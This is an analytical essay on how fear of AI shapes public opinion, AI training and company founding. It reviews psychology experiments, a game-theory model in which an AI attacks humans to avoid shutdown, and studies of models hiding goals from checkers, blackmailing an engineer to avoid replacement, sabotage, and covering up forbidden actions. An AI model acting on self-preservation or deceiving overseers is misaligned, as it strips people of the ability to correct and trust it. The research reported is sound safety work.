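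The result therefore shows that a story about a computer reading about the weather doesn't frighten people enough to change which policies they support, not that frightened people don't want regulation. Złotowski and colleagues did find more opposition to research, but the robots in their study could disregard orders, and cutting research is less drastic than a global ban. Also, one ban Pauketat and colleagues asked about was on AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with whether an assistant turns itself on.

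Pauketat and colleagues also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning that it could sense and feel. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion had feelings thought AI was more harmful and supported bans more. They also rated Corion's autonomy 37 points higher out of 100, although the descriptions covered only sentience. In the third and fourth experiments, the descriptions covered autonomy separately, and sentience no longer affected perceived harm. People may have feared what a machine with feelings would do rather than the feelings themselves.

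Autonomy made people more considerate of AI as well as more afraid of it. All participants read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home. Those who had read about the autonomous version were more likely to agree afterward that robots and AIs deserve respect. In two of the three experiments that varied autonomy, this effect was larger than the effect on fear. People can therefore become more concerned about treating a more independent machine fairly even as they become warier of it.

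### Changing what counts as human

The people in these experiments rated how threatened they felt. They could also respond by changing their idea of what makes humans special. When computers learned to play chess, people could stop thinking of chess as a distinctively human skill. Turing thought that people who dreaded thinking machines needed consolation more than refutation, and changing their idea of what makes humans special would be one way to console themselves.

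*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a 2025 article in *BMC Psychology*, describes three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, which the researchers defined as the capacity to think and act. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third group read nothing. All three groups then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

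People who had read about how well ChatGPT could think rated thinking as less essential to humans, at 4.65 on average, than people who had read about Roombas (5.20) or had read nothing (5.01). In the second experiment, reading about ChatGPT also made people more likely to say that the difference between humans and machines was becoming flimsy. It had no effect on how essential they considered emotions, desires and personality, so people can apparently still distinguish themselves from clever machines by their feelings.

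But the scale makes this hard to interpret. It ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans." After reading an article about ChatGPT, a participant could reasonably decide that planning mattered more to robots than they had thought, and lower their rating without thinking it mattered any less to humans. Separate ratings for humans and robots would have avoided the problem.

The third experiment was meant to show that the blurred boundary caused the change. Some participants read that robots' behavior was enough to prove that robots had humanlike agency. Others read that it wasn't, because different mechanisms produced the behavior. The first group rated agency as slightly less essential to humans, by about 0.24 standard deviations. However, the two texts also differed in how much agency they attributed to robots, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the blurred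 boundary.

If people do redefine humanity in this way, they could become less afraid of being surpassed by machines without becoming any safer. Someone who protects human dignity by deciding that feelings matter more than planning may be less troubled by a machine that plans better, and might also be more willing to let it do the planning. The researchers did not test whether people who changed their ratings went on to hand more decisions to machines.

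### Whether robots bring people together

Psychologists have reminded people of robots and measured how they feel about other human groups, with conflicting results. These experiments are a much milder test of whether a threat from machines would unite humans, as an alien invasion sometimes does in science fiction, or divide them, as de Garis predicted when he said humans would fight one another over whether to build artilects.

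*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) argued that robots can make the differences between people seem small. For example, Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but unlike robots, both are made of flesh and blood. Six studies with more than 3,300 participants tested whether thinking about robots made people identify with humanity as a whole and become less prejudiced.

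In one study, some people read an invented news article titled "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking human jobs, and others read one titled "Robots: Just a Fad?", which described the rise of automation as largely a myth. Readers of the first article named an average of 0.48 out of four groups, such as immigrants and people of another religion, that made them anxious about the future. Readers of the second named 0.68. The difference is small and barely statistically significant. Nobody read a neutral article, so "Just a Fad?" might have raised prejudice instead of "Here to Stay?" lowering it.

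In another study, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of the same four groups as doctors, politicians, military commanders or spouses for their children. Half also rated a humanoid robot for each role, and they rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Jackson and colleagues interpreted this as a drop in prejudice, but the human groups may simply have looked better in comparison with a robot, in which case adding any clearly unsuitable candidate might have had the same effect.

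The results of a third study are harder to dismiss. More than 700 people played the treasurer of an imaginary future community and divided bonuses among its workers. An equal share was $100. When every worker was human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When about a quarter of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between Asian and white workers also shrank, but that difference could have been due to chance.

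In another study, people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time when they were anxious, or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots placed about one more human group, out of twelve, in the same category as themselves, but they were no less prejudiced overall than the others. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the sorting task distracted people and weakened the effect of the writing. Feeling slightly closer to other groups may also not be enough to change how people judge them.

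Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*. In several experiments, they varied how threatened people felt by robots and found that those who felt more threatened were less willing to help others. A shared anxiety about humanity's prospects seemed to be part of the reason. In one experiment with 161 participants, those who felt threatened also did less when researchers asked them to write letters encouraging someone in need.

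Their most direct challenge to Jackson and colleagues was an experiment with 400 people that used the earlier team's method of showing news pages about robots. Participants who felt more threatened became less willing to help outgroups, but no less willing to help their own group. If robots made all humans feel like one group, willingness to help outgroups should have risen the most.

Xu and colleagues also analyzed a survey of 27,901 Europeans, but they gave everyone in a country the same national generosity score. The analysis therefore compares 28 countries and can't show that frightened individuals give less to charity. Richer countries also had much higher generosity scores. The researchers did compare individuals in a second survey, of 26,751 people. Those who felt more threatened by robots were slightly less supportive of humanitarian aid, with a correlation of −0.15, but fear of robots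 may not have been the cause.

Both teams could be partly right, because Jackson and colleagues mostly asked how people felt about other groups, while Xu and colleagues asked what people would do for them. Someone worried about losing a job to a robot might feel more sympathy for an immigrant in the same position and still have less to give. The bonuses in the American study cost participants nothing, because the money was imaginary and came from a community budget.

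The way people imagine automation may matter too. IFOW's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, a British institute's summary of the American research, notes that prejudice is high in the countries where automation is moving fastest. The team's explanation, it reports, is that when jobs slowly disappear with no obvious culprit, people blame the other workers competing for those that remain. They may feel more solidarity with everyone a robot could replace if they can see it doing the work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* also describes how competition for jobs strains relations between native-born workers and immigrants.

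People are more likely to lose work to software than to a humanoid robot, so the first situation is probably more common. That gives little reason to expect fear of AI to unite humanity. It also gives no good reason to expect de Garis's war, since being slightly less willing to help a stranger is very different from being willing to kill one.

### From a robot to a superintelligence

None of these researchers asked people to imagine a superintelligence. The closest they came was the claim that robots could beat humans at chess and tennis, which is a modest sort of superiority. Those skills don't enable a robot to run an economy or escape from its owners, so people who felt no more threatened after hearing the claim may have been reasonable. They might react very differently to a superintelligence.

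The experiments are better at showing what changes a fear than where it came from. Even the Americans who saw NAO and heard no comparison with humans rated realistic threat at 4.49, above the middle of the scale. They had brought most of that sense of threat with them, from films, the news or their own thinking, and their reactions to a four-minute video couldn't show how they had acquired it. The researchers also measured most reactions within minutes, so the effects might have disappeared by the next day.

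Familiarity may also change the reactions. Ferrari and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 24 people met a Geminoid in person, and 45 of the 70 comments researchers recorded included something positive. Most participants in the older experiments had probably never talked with a capable machine. Many people now do every day, and they may no longer find it remarkable that software can outperform them at a mental task.

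A superintelligence could run in a data center without a body, so it is also unclear which of its features would affect people as a robot's face does. Yogeeswaran and colleagues wondered whether people would find a very capable but plainly mechanical robot completely unthreatening because they would see it as an appliance. If so, and if the same is true of software, people could feel least threatened by the most capable machines. But a chatbot talks, which makes it less like an appliance than a snake-like robot is. People might respond to humanlike conversation as they did to the Geminoid's hair and skin, in which case their fear would depend partly on how friendly or human a company made its product sound.

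Illustrating a warning about AI with a menacing android may frighten people, but it might also leave them feeling safe with a system that has no face and is much harder to switch off. It would be better to draw attention to disobedience, since it directly affects whether people can keep control, although an obedient machine can also be dangerous in its owner's hands.

The fear of a kind master is the hardest to study this way. Złotowski and colleagues compared robots that could disregard commands with robots that couldn't, but they didn't tell participants whether the disobedient robots meant well. Sparrow would object to those robots either way. People who found a disobedient machine threatening only when they doubted its kindness would be afraid of harm, while people who objected even when they were sure of its kindness would share Sparrow's concern about freedom.

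## Whether expecting hostility from AI helps to produce it

Fear of AI could make AI more dangerous. An AI that can predict what people will do might attack them because it expects their fear to lead them to attack it. A language model trained on thousands of stories about treacherous machines might also learn that AIs are treacherous and behave that way itself.

Only a machine with aims of its own and the foresight to pursue them would strike first. A machine could copy a story about hostile AI without having either, so this kind of imitation could affect much simpler systems, including the chatbots people already use.

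### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that today's law pushes people and AI toward conflict. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. Because the AI is the company's property, the police and courts would side with the company if the AI resisted. An AI with its own goals therefore has a reason to prevent its shutdown by stopping the company and anyone likely to help it.

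They imagine a game in which humans and AI can each attack the other side or leave it alone. An attack is anything that aims to stop the other side from pursuing its goals for good. For humans, this includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, so a company could "attack" in the course of routine maintenance. Salib and Goldstein give each outcome a score:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
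|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the dilemma depends on their order.

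In this game, neither side's decision to attack depends on what it expects the other to do, so the result is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. An AI that was certain of people's good intentions would still gain by attacking them, because a successful surprise attack would leave it better off than peace. Threatening it with punishment wouldn't help either, since it already expects people to shut it down for good.

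### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights without being human or conscious. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal. A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

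In their model, each trade is worth 3 points to each side. An attack can win a side 5,000 points but ends the game, whereas the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than it could have won by attacking.

Expectations now matter because a side that trades peacefully gets nothing if the other attacks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Suppose trade would eventually be worth 6,000 points to each side, and the AI thinks humans will stay peaceful with probability *p*. It can expect 6,000*p* from trading and 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or 1,000 + 4,000*p*, from attacking, so trading is better only if *p* is above one half. If trade were worth 10,000 points, *p* would only have to be above one sixth.

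In this second game, the adversarial attitude could lead an AI to attack. If trade was worth 6,000 points, attacking would become the AI's better choice once people's threats lowered its estimate of the chance of peace from 60 percent to 40 percent. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would have the opposite effect, by showing them that people mean to cooperate.

But the same arithmetic can favor precautions. Suppose people's defenses halved what the AI could gain by attacking. It could then expect only 500 + 2,000*p* from an attack, so trading would be better whenever *p* was above one in eight. Salib and Goldstein suggest defenses of this kind, such as a global system for shutting down rogue AIs that works only some of the time, or one that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. But a global off switch would also be an effective weapon for a human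 first strike, so building one might make the AI less sure that people were peaceful, even if it also made the AI less willing to attack.

Salib and Goldstein are less confident in rights that only protect an AI's welfare, such as a right not to be deleted needlessly. People could still make the AI work for them almost all the time, and it would obey because rebelling would leave it worse off. For this to last, the AI must get more than 1,000 points, or it would rebel, and humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better by leaving it alone. Sharing 5,000 points can satisfy both conditions. If a one-sided attack were slightly less profitable and there were only 3,999 points to share, no division would work. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise that cost them money.

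### What the argument takes for granted

Salib and Goldstein assume that an AI has goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and has what they call moderate power. A weak system has little to gain by fighting, because people can still switch it off. They write that "We are dead either way" if a system could defeat humanity easily and with little loss to itself, because such a system has no reason to bargain.

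They think there is a wide range between these extremes, because trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. An AI might leave people to maintain its data centers so that it could use its own computing power for something more valuable. This arrangement would fail if people needed so much energy to live that the AI gained more by taking that energy than by employing them.

Trade also has to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving future gains less weight, and suggest that including it would generally just mean the two sides had to trade more times. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after each trade that dealings will end, the two sides can expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 points to each, and an attack is better again, no matter how patient they are. Trade is worth more than 5,000 points only if the chance of its ending is below 6 in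 10,000 each time. That condition is easier to meet if the sides trade thousands of times a day.

There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could copy itself a million times or become much more intelligent in a year, as an AI might.

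An AI with an income could also use it to become powerful enough that it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would then make matters worse, since humans might have had some chance of winning an earlier fight. They would not let AIs improve themselves freely, reproduce without oversight or keep their activities private. These limits would be hard to enforce if the AIs were cleverer than the inspectors.

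The assumption about goals matters most. If an AI doesn't mind being replaced, it loses nothing by being shut down and has no reason to strike first. When Yudkowsky called for sympathy with the AI in 2001, he was hoping for a machine that would never come into this conflict with people, while Salib and Goldstein are planning for the possibility that nobody knows how to build one.

### Gentleness without trust

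In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the first essay of his 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith looked for a way to be open to AI without assuming that it was safe. He agreed that building a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, is frightening, but he thought that calling AIs "tools" or "competitors" left a lot out. He wanted people to consider that some of them might also be fellow creatures, and to approach them with more curiosity and respect.

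He took one example from the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster visits a wild octopus every day until she reaches out and touches his hand. Another came from *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and would not put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if he were with "people wearing bear costumes."

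Carlsmith thought Treadwell was right to see bears as fellow creatures but wrong to expect them to feel the same about him. This mistake could be easier to make with AIs, which he says will be "wearing human costumes," because companies train them to seem human and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

Foster risked little by being gentle with an octopus. Treadwell could have kept his affection for the bears and still put up a fence. That would be harder with a superintelligence, because a barrier strong enough to protect us from it might also imprison it. Carlsmith doesn't say how to choose between gentleness and protecting ourselves when they conflict. But he does show that fear and sympathy can go together. He points out that enemy soldiers have frightened families too, and that this is no reason to fight the Nazis without weapons.

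Gentleness also has no direct effect on an AI that only calculates its own advantage. It would help indirectly if it led people to make promises the AI could rely on, or to find out what the AI wanted before a conflict began.

### Teaching models with stories about AI

Language models learn from what people write about AI, including warnings, news reports and science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects how a model behaves. They trained models from scratch, varying only the amount of text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

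The researchers trained one model on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and a second on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs, which behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. The invented documents made up about 1 percent of the training text and included research papers, news articles and film plots, all written by other language models.

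To measure the results, Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to its developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from the people who check it. The second choice counts as misaligned. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

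| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about good behavior had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the questions without matching documents. Training on more documents about bad behavior had a small effect that did not carry over, which is weak support for the idea that warnings make AI worse. The ordinary training text may already have included so many examples of bad AI behavior that a few more made little difference.

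Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the scores of 45 and 51 percent are close to chance and don't show that either model had a consistent tendency to misbehave. The researchers could also afford only one full training run of each kind. They asked every question in eight formats and with the answers in both orders to reduce the effect of wording, but a second run with the same documents might still have differed by a few points. Chance is much less likely to explain the fall from 45 to 9 percent.

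Tice and colleagues used lists of words to find and remove text about AI, which cut about 9 percent of the documents from the main stage of training. These documents included general discussion of AI as well as text about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The lower scores therefore don't show whether warnings, films or something else had done the harm.

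### Whether the effect lasts

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models a simple version of the further training that companies do before releasing a model. Afterward, when the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time and the one trained on text about good AI chose it 9 percent of the time, a gap of 25 points, down from 36.

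After the further training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI unexpectedly behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behavior may be easier for a model to unlearn if its training included clear examples of it. But some of the harm did last when they added the same kind of stories only near the end of pretraining, so the timing of a warning may matter as much as its content.

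Nobody knows how well these results carry over to the largest commercial models, which are many times bigger and go through much longer training after pretraining. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that what a model learns in pretraining may become harder to change as models grow, which would make the effect more important. But a more capable model may be better at distinguishing a story from an instruction.

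The test also measured choices between two written answers, with nothing at stake. A model with 6.9 billion parameters can't carry out a long plan to deceive anyone, so the researchers could not test for that behavior. Teaching a model to do something narrowly harmful, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, and earlier training on text about good AI did not prevent this.

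### Better stories for Claude

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried something similar on much more capable models. They wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing an engineer in the test where it learns that the company is about to replace it. They gave a model stories about AIs that acted well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

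The stories, which weren't about blackmail, often showed an AI having an ordinary but difficult conversation, setting reasonable limits or dealing calmly with criticism. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether these details mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. The improvement lasted through a later stage of training in which the model learned by earning rewards.

They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, an expectation it had most likely picked up from science fiction. As evidence, they point out that Claude behaved worse in another test when the AI in the scenario had a different name. It seemed to have learned how Claude should behave more thoroughly than how AIs in general should.

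According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic said the blackmail came mainly from internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." In the experiments, stories about AI behaving well reduced the blackmail, but this doesn't prove that stories about evil AI caused it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that didn't come from a lack of aspirin. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to train a Claude model without the stories about evil AI, which would be very expensive. Tice and colleagues did this only with small models, and they also removed most other writing about AI.

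Other kinds of training were more efficient than stories. In another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across three tests, on blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Showing it thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the figure fell to about 3 percent. The researchers got similar results with far less text by training Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas.

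Training on examples that closely resembled the tests improved Claude's scores on those tests much more than it improved its behavior elsewhere. This is a serious problem for AI safety, because such training can hide a fault without fixing it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on advice and stories carried over better to other situations. Anthropic has used these methods on every model released since Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers had no systematic evidence of how well the methods work as models get more capable.

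Seven months later, the company was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Good stories may have helped, but they had not solved the problem, since Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do.

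### Whether protecting models makes them harder to control

If models learn from how people write about them, they may also learn from how people treat them. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban took effect on November 12 and applies only to extreme cases. Users can still lose their temper with Claude, write dark fiction with it, or test it for research.

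The constitution explains some of the thinking behind this. Anthropic describes powerful AI models as "a new kind of force in the world" and hopes that their makers can help them "embody the best in humanity." It says it doesn't know whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake), but takes the possibility seriously enough to be careful. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, and says Claude needn't see humans and AIs as opposing camps.

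Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs are "internally hollow" and do not feel or suffer. Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude to read, so he thinks the company is teaching Claude that it may be conscious and that people may owe it something. He considers this a disastrous way to train a machine, and expects a machine trained this way to act as if it were entitled to freedom and rights. Controlling something cleverer than all of humanity would already be very hard, he argued, and controlling one that believed this about itself "may well be impossible."

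Suleyman has continued his attack since the ban. In a podcast interview covered in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous." According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he said that Microsoft would not adopt similar measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he had his job.

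Suleyman's claims about consciousness and control don't depend on each other. He could be wrong about consciousness and right about control, because a machine could learn to demand rights from text about machines that do so, whether or not it felt anything. The experiments with stories give this some support, since they suggest that a model's idea of what an AI is like can affect what it does.

But the most relevant result counts against him. Training on documents about the constitution, together with the stories, made Claude much less likely to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. A Claude model trained on ethical advice faced the same situation and showed the opposite of the entitlement he predicts, writing that an AI that would blackmail its operators was "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down."

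The study by Kutasov and colleagues isn't a fair test of Suleyman's prediction, though, because it didn't measure the effect of the constitution's passages on moral status separately. The constitution covers many other subjects, and those passages may have done all the good. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same documents, leaving out the passages on moral status for one copy. They could then see which copy more often resisted being shut down, deceived its operators or asked for more freedom. If the copies behaved alike, Suleyman would have much less reason to worry about the passages on moral status.

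If Anthropic took his advice, it would also be training Claude to claim a certainty that the company doesn't have, because Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude is a moral patient. A model that learned to claim false certainty on this subject might learn to do it on others. Anthropic could instead have Claude say that the question is open and that Claude should accept human control whatever the answer is.

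The ban on abuse is a separate matter, because it restricts users and need not involve telling Claude anything. Salib and Goldstein's reasoning implies that it would do little for safety, because Anthropic can still retrain or retire Claude whenever it likes, and that is what a machine with its own goals would have to fear. They would disagree with Suleyman about rights, however. He thinks rights would make AIs harder to control, while they think some rights would give AIs something to lose. Their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious.

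### What to do about the warnings

Even if writing about dangerous AI can make AI more dangerous, one writer who stopped would make almost no difference. An article of 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, would make up about one part in 370 million of the training data for each of Tice and colleagues' models. The documents the researchers added were equal to more than three million such articles. If everyone stopped, the effect on models might be larger, but voters and governments wouldn't hear about the danger, and engineers would find it harder to learn from one another's mistakes.

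AI companies choose their models' training text, so they could leave out the warnings about AI without anyone having to stop publishing them. Removing most of the text about AI did help in the small models. But a model trained without text about deceptive AI would be less useful to researchers trying to prevent deception. If it was capable enough, it might also conclude, like the coffee robot, that it can't finish its task if it is switched off, even without science fiction in its training text.

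The case for removing some technical details is stronger. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. A description of a general danger helps a model much less, and people have more need to read it.

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. Models trained on the added examples lost only a little general ability, scoring 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a company might be able to improve a nearly finished model this way.

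In many of the good examples, an AI considered deceiving people or taking power, then decided against it and explained why. This suggests that writers can warn honestly about the danger and still be a good influence on models. A story in which a machine turns on its makers, with no explanation of what it should have done instead, may be a worse influence than a detailed account of the same temptation.

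A model might still learn only what a good AI is supposed to say. Lindsey reports that newer Claude models are better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes this pretense harder to catch by reading what they write. Anthropic's researchers are therefore trying to detect misbehavior from a model's internal activity.

Better stories would also have little effect on a machine that already had its own goals and was deciding whether to strike first. Stories about loyal robots, however many, would give it no evidence of whether people would keep their side of a bargain. It could learn more about that from how people had treated earlier AIs.

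## What the fear has done in companies and politics

Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence responded by founding companies to build it. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI and later sued it. At the trial in April 2026, he testified that OpenAI exists because the Google cofounder Larry Page once called him a "specieist," meaning someone who favors humans over future digital life-forms (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026).

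Musk was recalling the argument about a decade later, in a lawsuit he had brought himself. Older accounts confirm that the argument happened, but emails from the time give little reason to think that OpenAI was founded because of an insult.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing the two men argue at a party in Napa Valley on July 18, 2015. Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. He thought things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times, Page accused him of treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

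Page had fears too, mainly that paranoia about AI would delay the future he wanted or lead the military to take AI over.

Tegmark published this account years before the lawsuit, and he included Page's reasons as well as the insult. But he wasn't neutral. He had cofounded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, and Musk had pledged that January to fund its AI safety research program.

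The plan for OpenAI was older than this party. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message that Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. On June 24 he sent an outline of the lab's mission, staff and governance, and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

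Musk had therefore accepted the outline 24 days before the party. An insult in July may have made him more determined, but it can't have given anyone the idea.

But the date of the insult is uncertain. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley, early enough to have influenced the plan. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who interviewed two of the guests, agree with Tegmark on July 2015. The men may have had the same argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house.

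At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind, a London AI lab he had invested in. He tried to raise money to stop the sale, and told Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* guessed that if Page had never insulted him, Musk would have found some other complaint about his competitors. That seems likely, since Altman's first email was about Google and didn't mention Page's views on digital life.

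### Why frightened people built AI

Musk's fear first made him cautious. In 2012 Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of people, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. In 2015 he paid for safety research and, by his own account, met President Obama to suggest regulating AI. That year he told the blog Wait But Why, "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it."

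Two years later he had changed his mind. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, he recalled that sounding the alarm "was clearly having no impact," so he would have to "try to help develop it in a way that's good." This interview is better evidence of his motives than his testimony, because he gave it in 2017, before he had fallen out with OpenAI.

The reasoning, much like Bailey's in 2007, is that if nobody can stop the technology, careful people should build it before careless people do. People who fear it therefore have a reason to build it quickly. In February 2016, OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman asked Musk how much to pay new researchers. Musk told him to offer more, adding that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if a lab with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

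DeepMind's founders would hardly have seen themselves this way. They too had started their lab believing they understood the risks and could protect the world from them. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered them more money than Google did, but they sold to Google because it agreed that nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee the lab's most advanced AI. But Isaacson reports that the safety council Google agreed to create met only once.

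In 2021 Dario Amodei and about 15 colleagues, who thought OpenAI had become too commercial, founded Anthropic. In 2023 Musk told Isaacson that he was founding another company, xAI, because he needed to "focus on making AI safe." That spring he also signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments for six months.

A more careful company that joins the race to build superintelligence can lower the risk of catastrophe, but only if it doesn't make everyone hurry too much. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if Google builds superintelligence alone. A rival then joins that has an even chance of winning and would bring only a 10 percent risk if it won. The overall risk falls to 15 percent. But if competition leads both companies to take less care, and this adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk is higher than if the rival had stayed out.

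OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race to build AI. In January 2018, Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email, he asked for a massive data center, custom chips and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

Companies would have raced to build AI even if nobody had been afraid of it. In 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded, Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned their services. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu didn't need a theory of superintelligence to see that neural networks would be valuable, and they bid the price up to $44 million. Hinton stopped the auction there because he wanted to work for Google.

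OpenAI probably would not have existed in the same form without its founders' fear of Google, which appears throughout their emails. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, and Google then rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard. The fear therefore probably sped up the race, but nobody can know by how much, because that depends on when someone else would have released something like ChatGPT.

### Who would control the machine

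OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about who would own a powerful AI as about the AI itself. In April 2016, a reporter asked for Musk's response to Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical." Musk wrote to an assistant that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person," and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI.

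Publishing the research was one way to distribute power, but in January 2016 a correspondent whose name is left out of the published emails warned Musk that it might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summarized the worry. If an AI could improve very suddenly, and a safe one was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe one. Sutskever thought that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it attracted recruits, but that the lab should become less open as it got closer to success, and Musk agreed.

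OpenAI had promised openness to people who feared a monopoly, and now planned to share less in order to protect them from unsafe AI. The founders also wanted many AIs of similar ability, so that the others could keep any bad one in check. That is hard to arrange if the leading lab keeps its methods secret.

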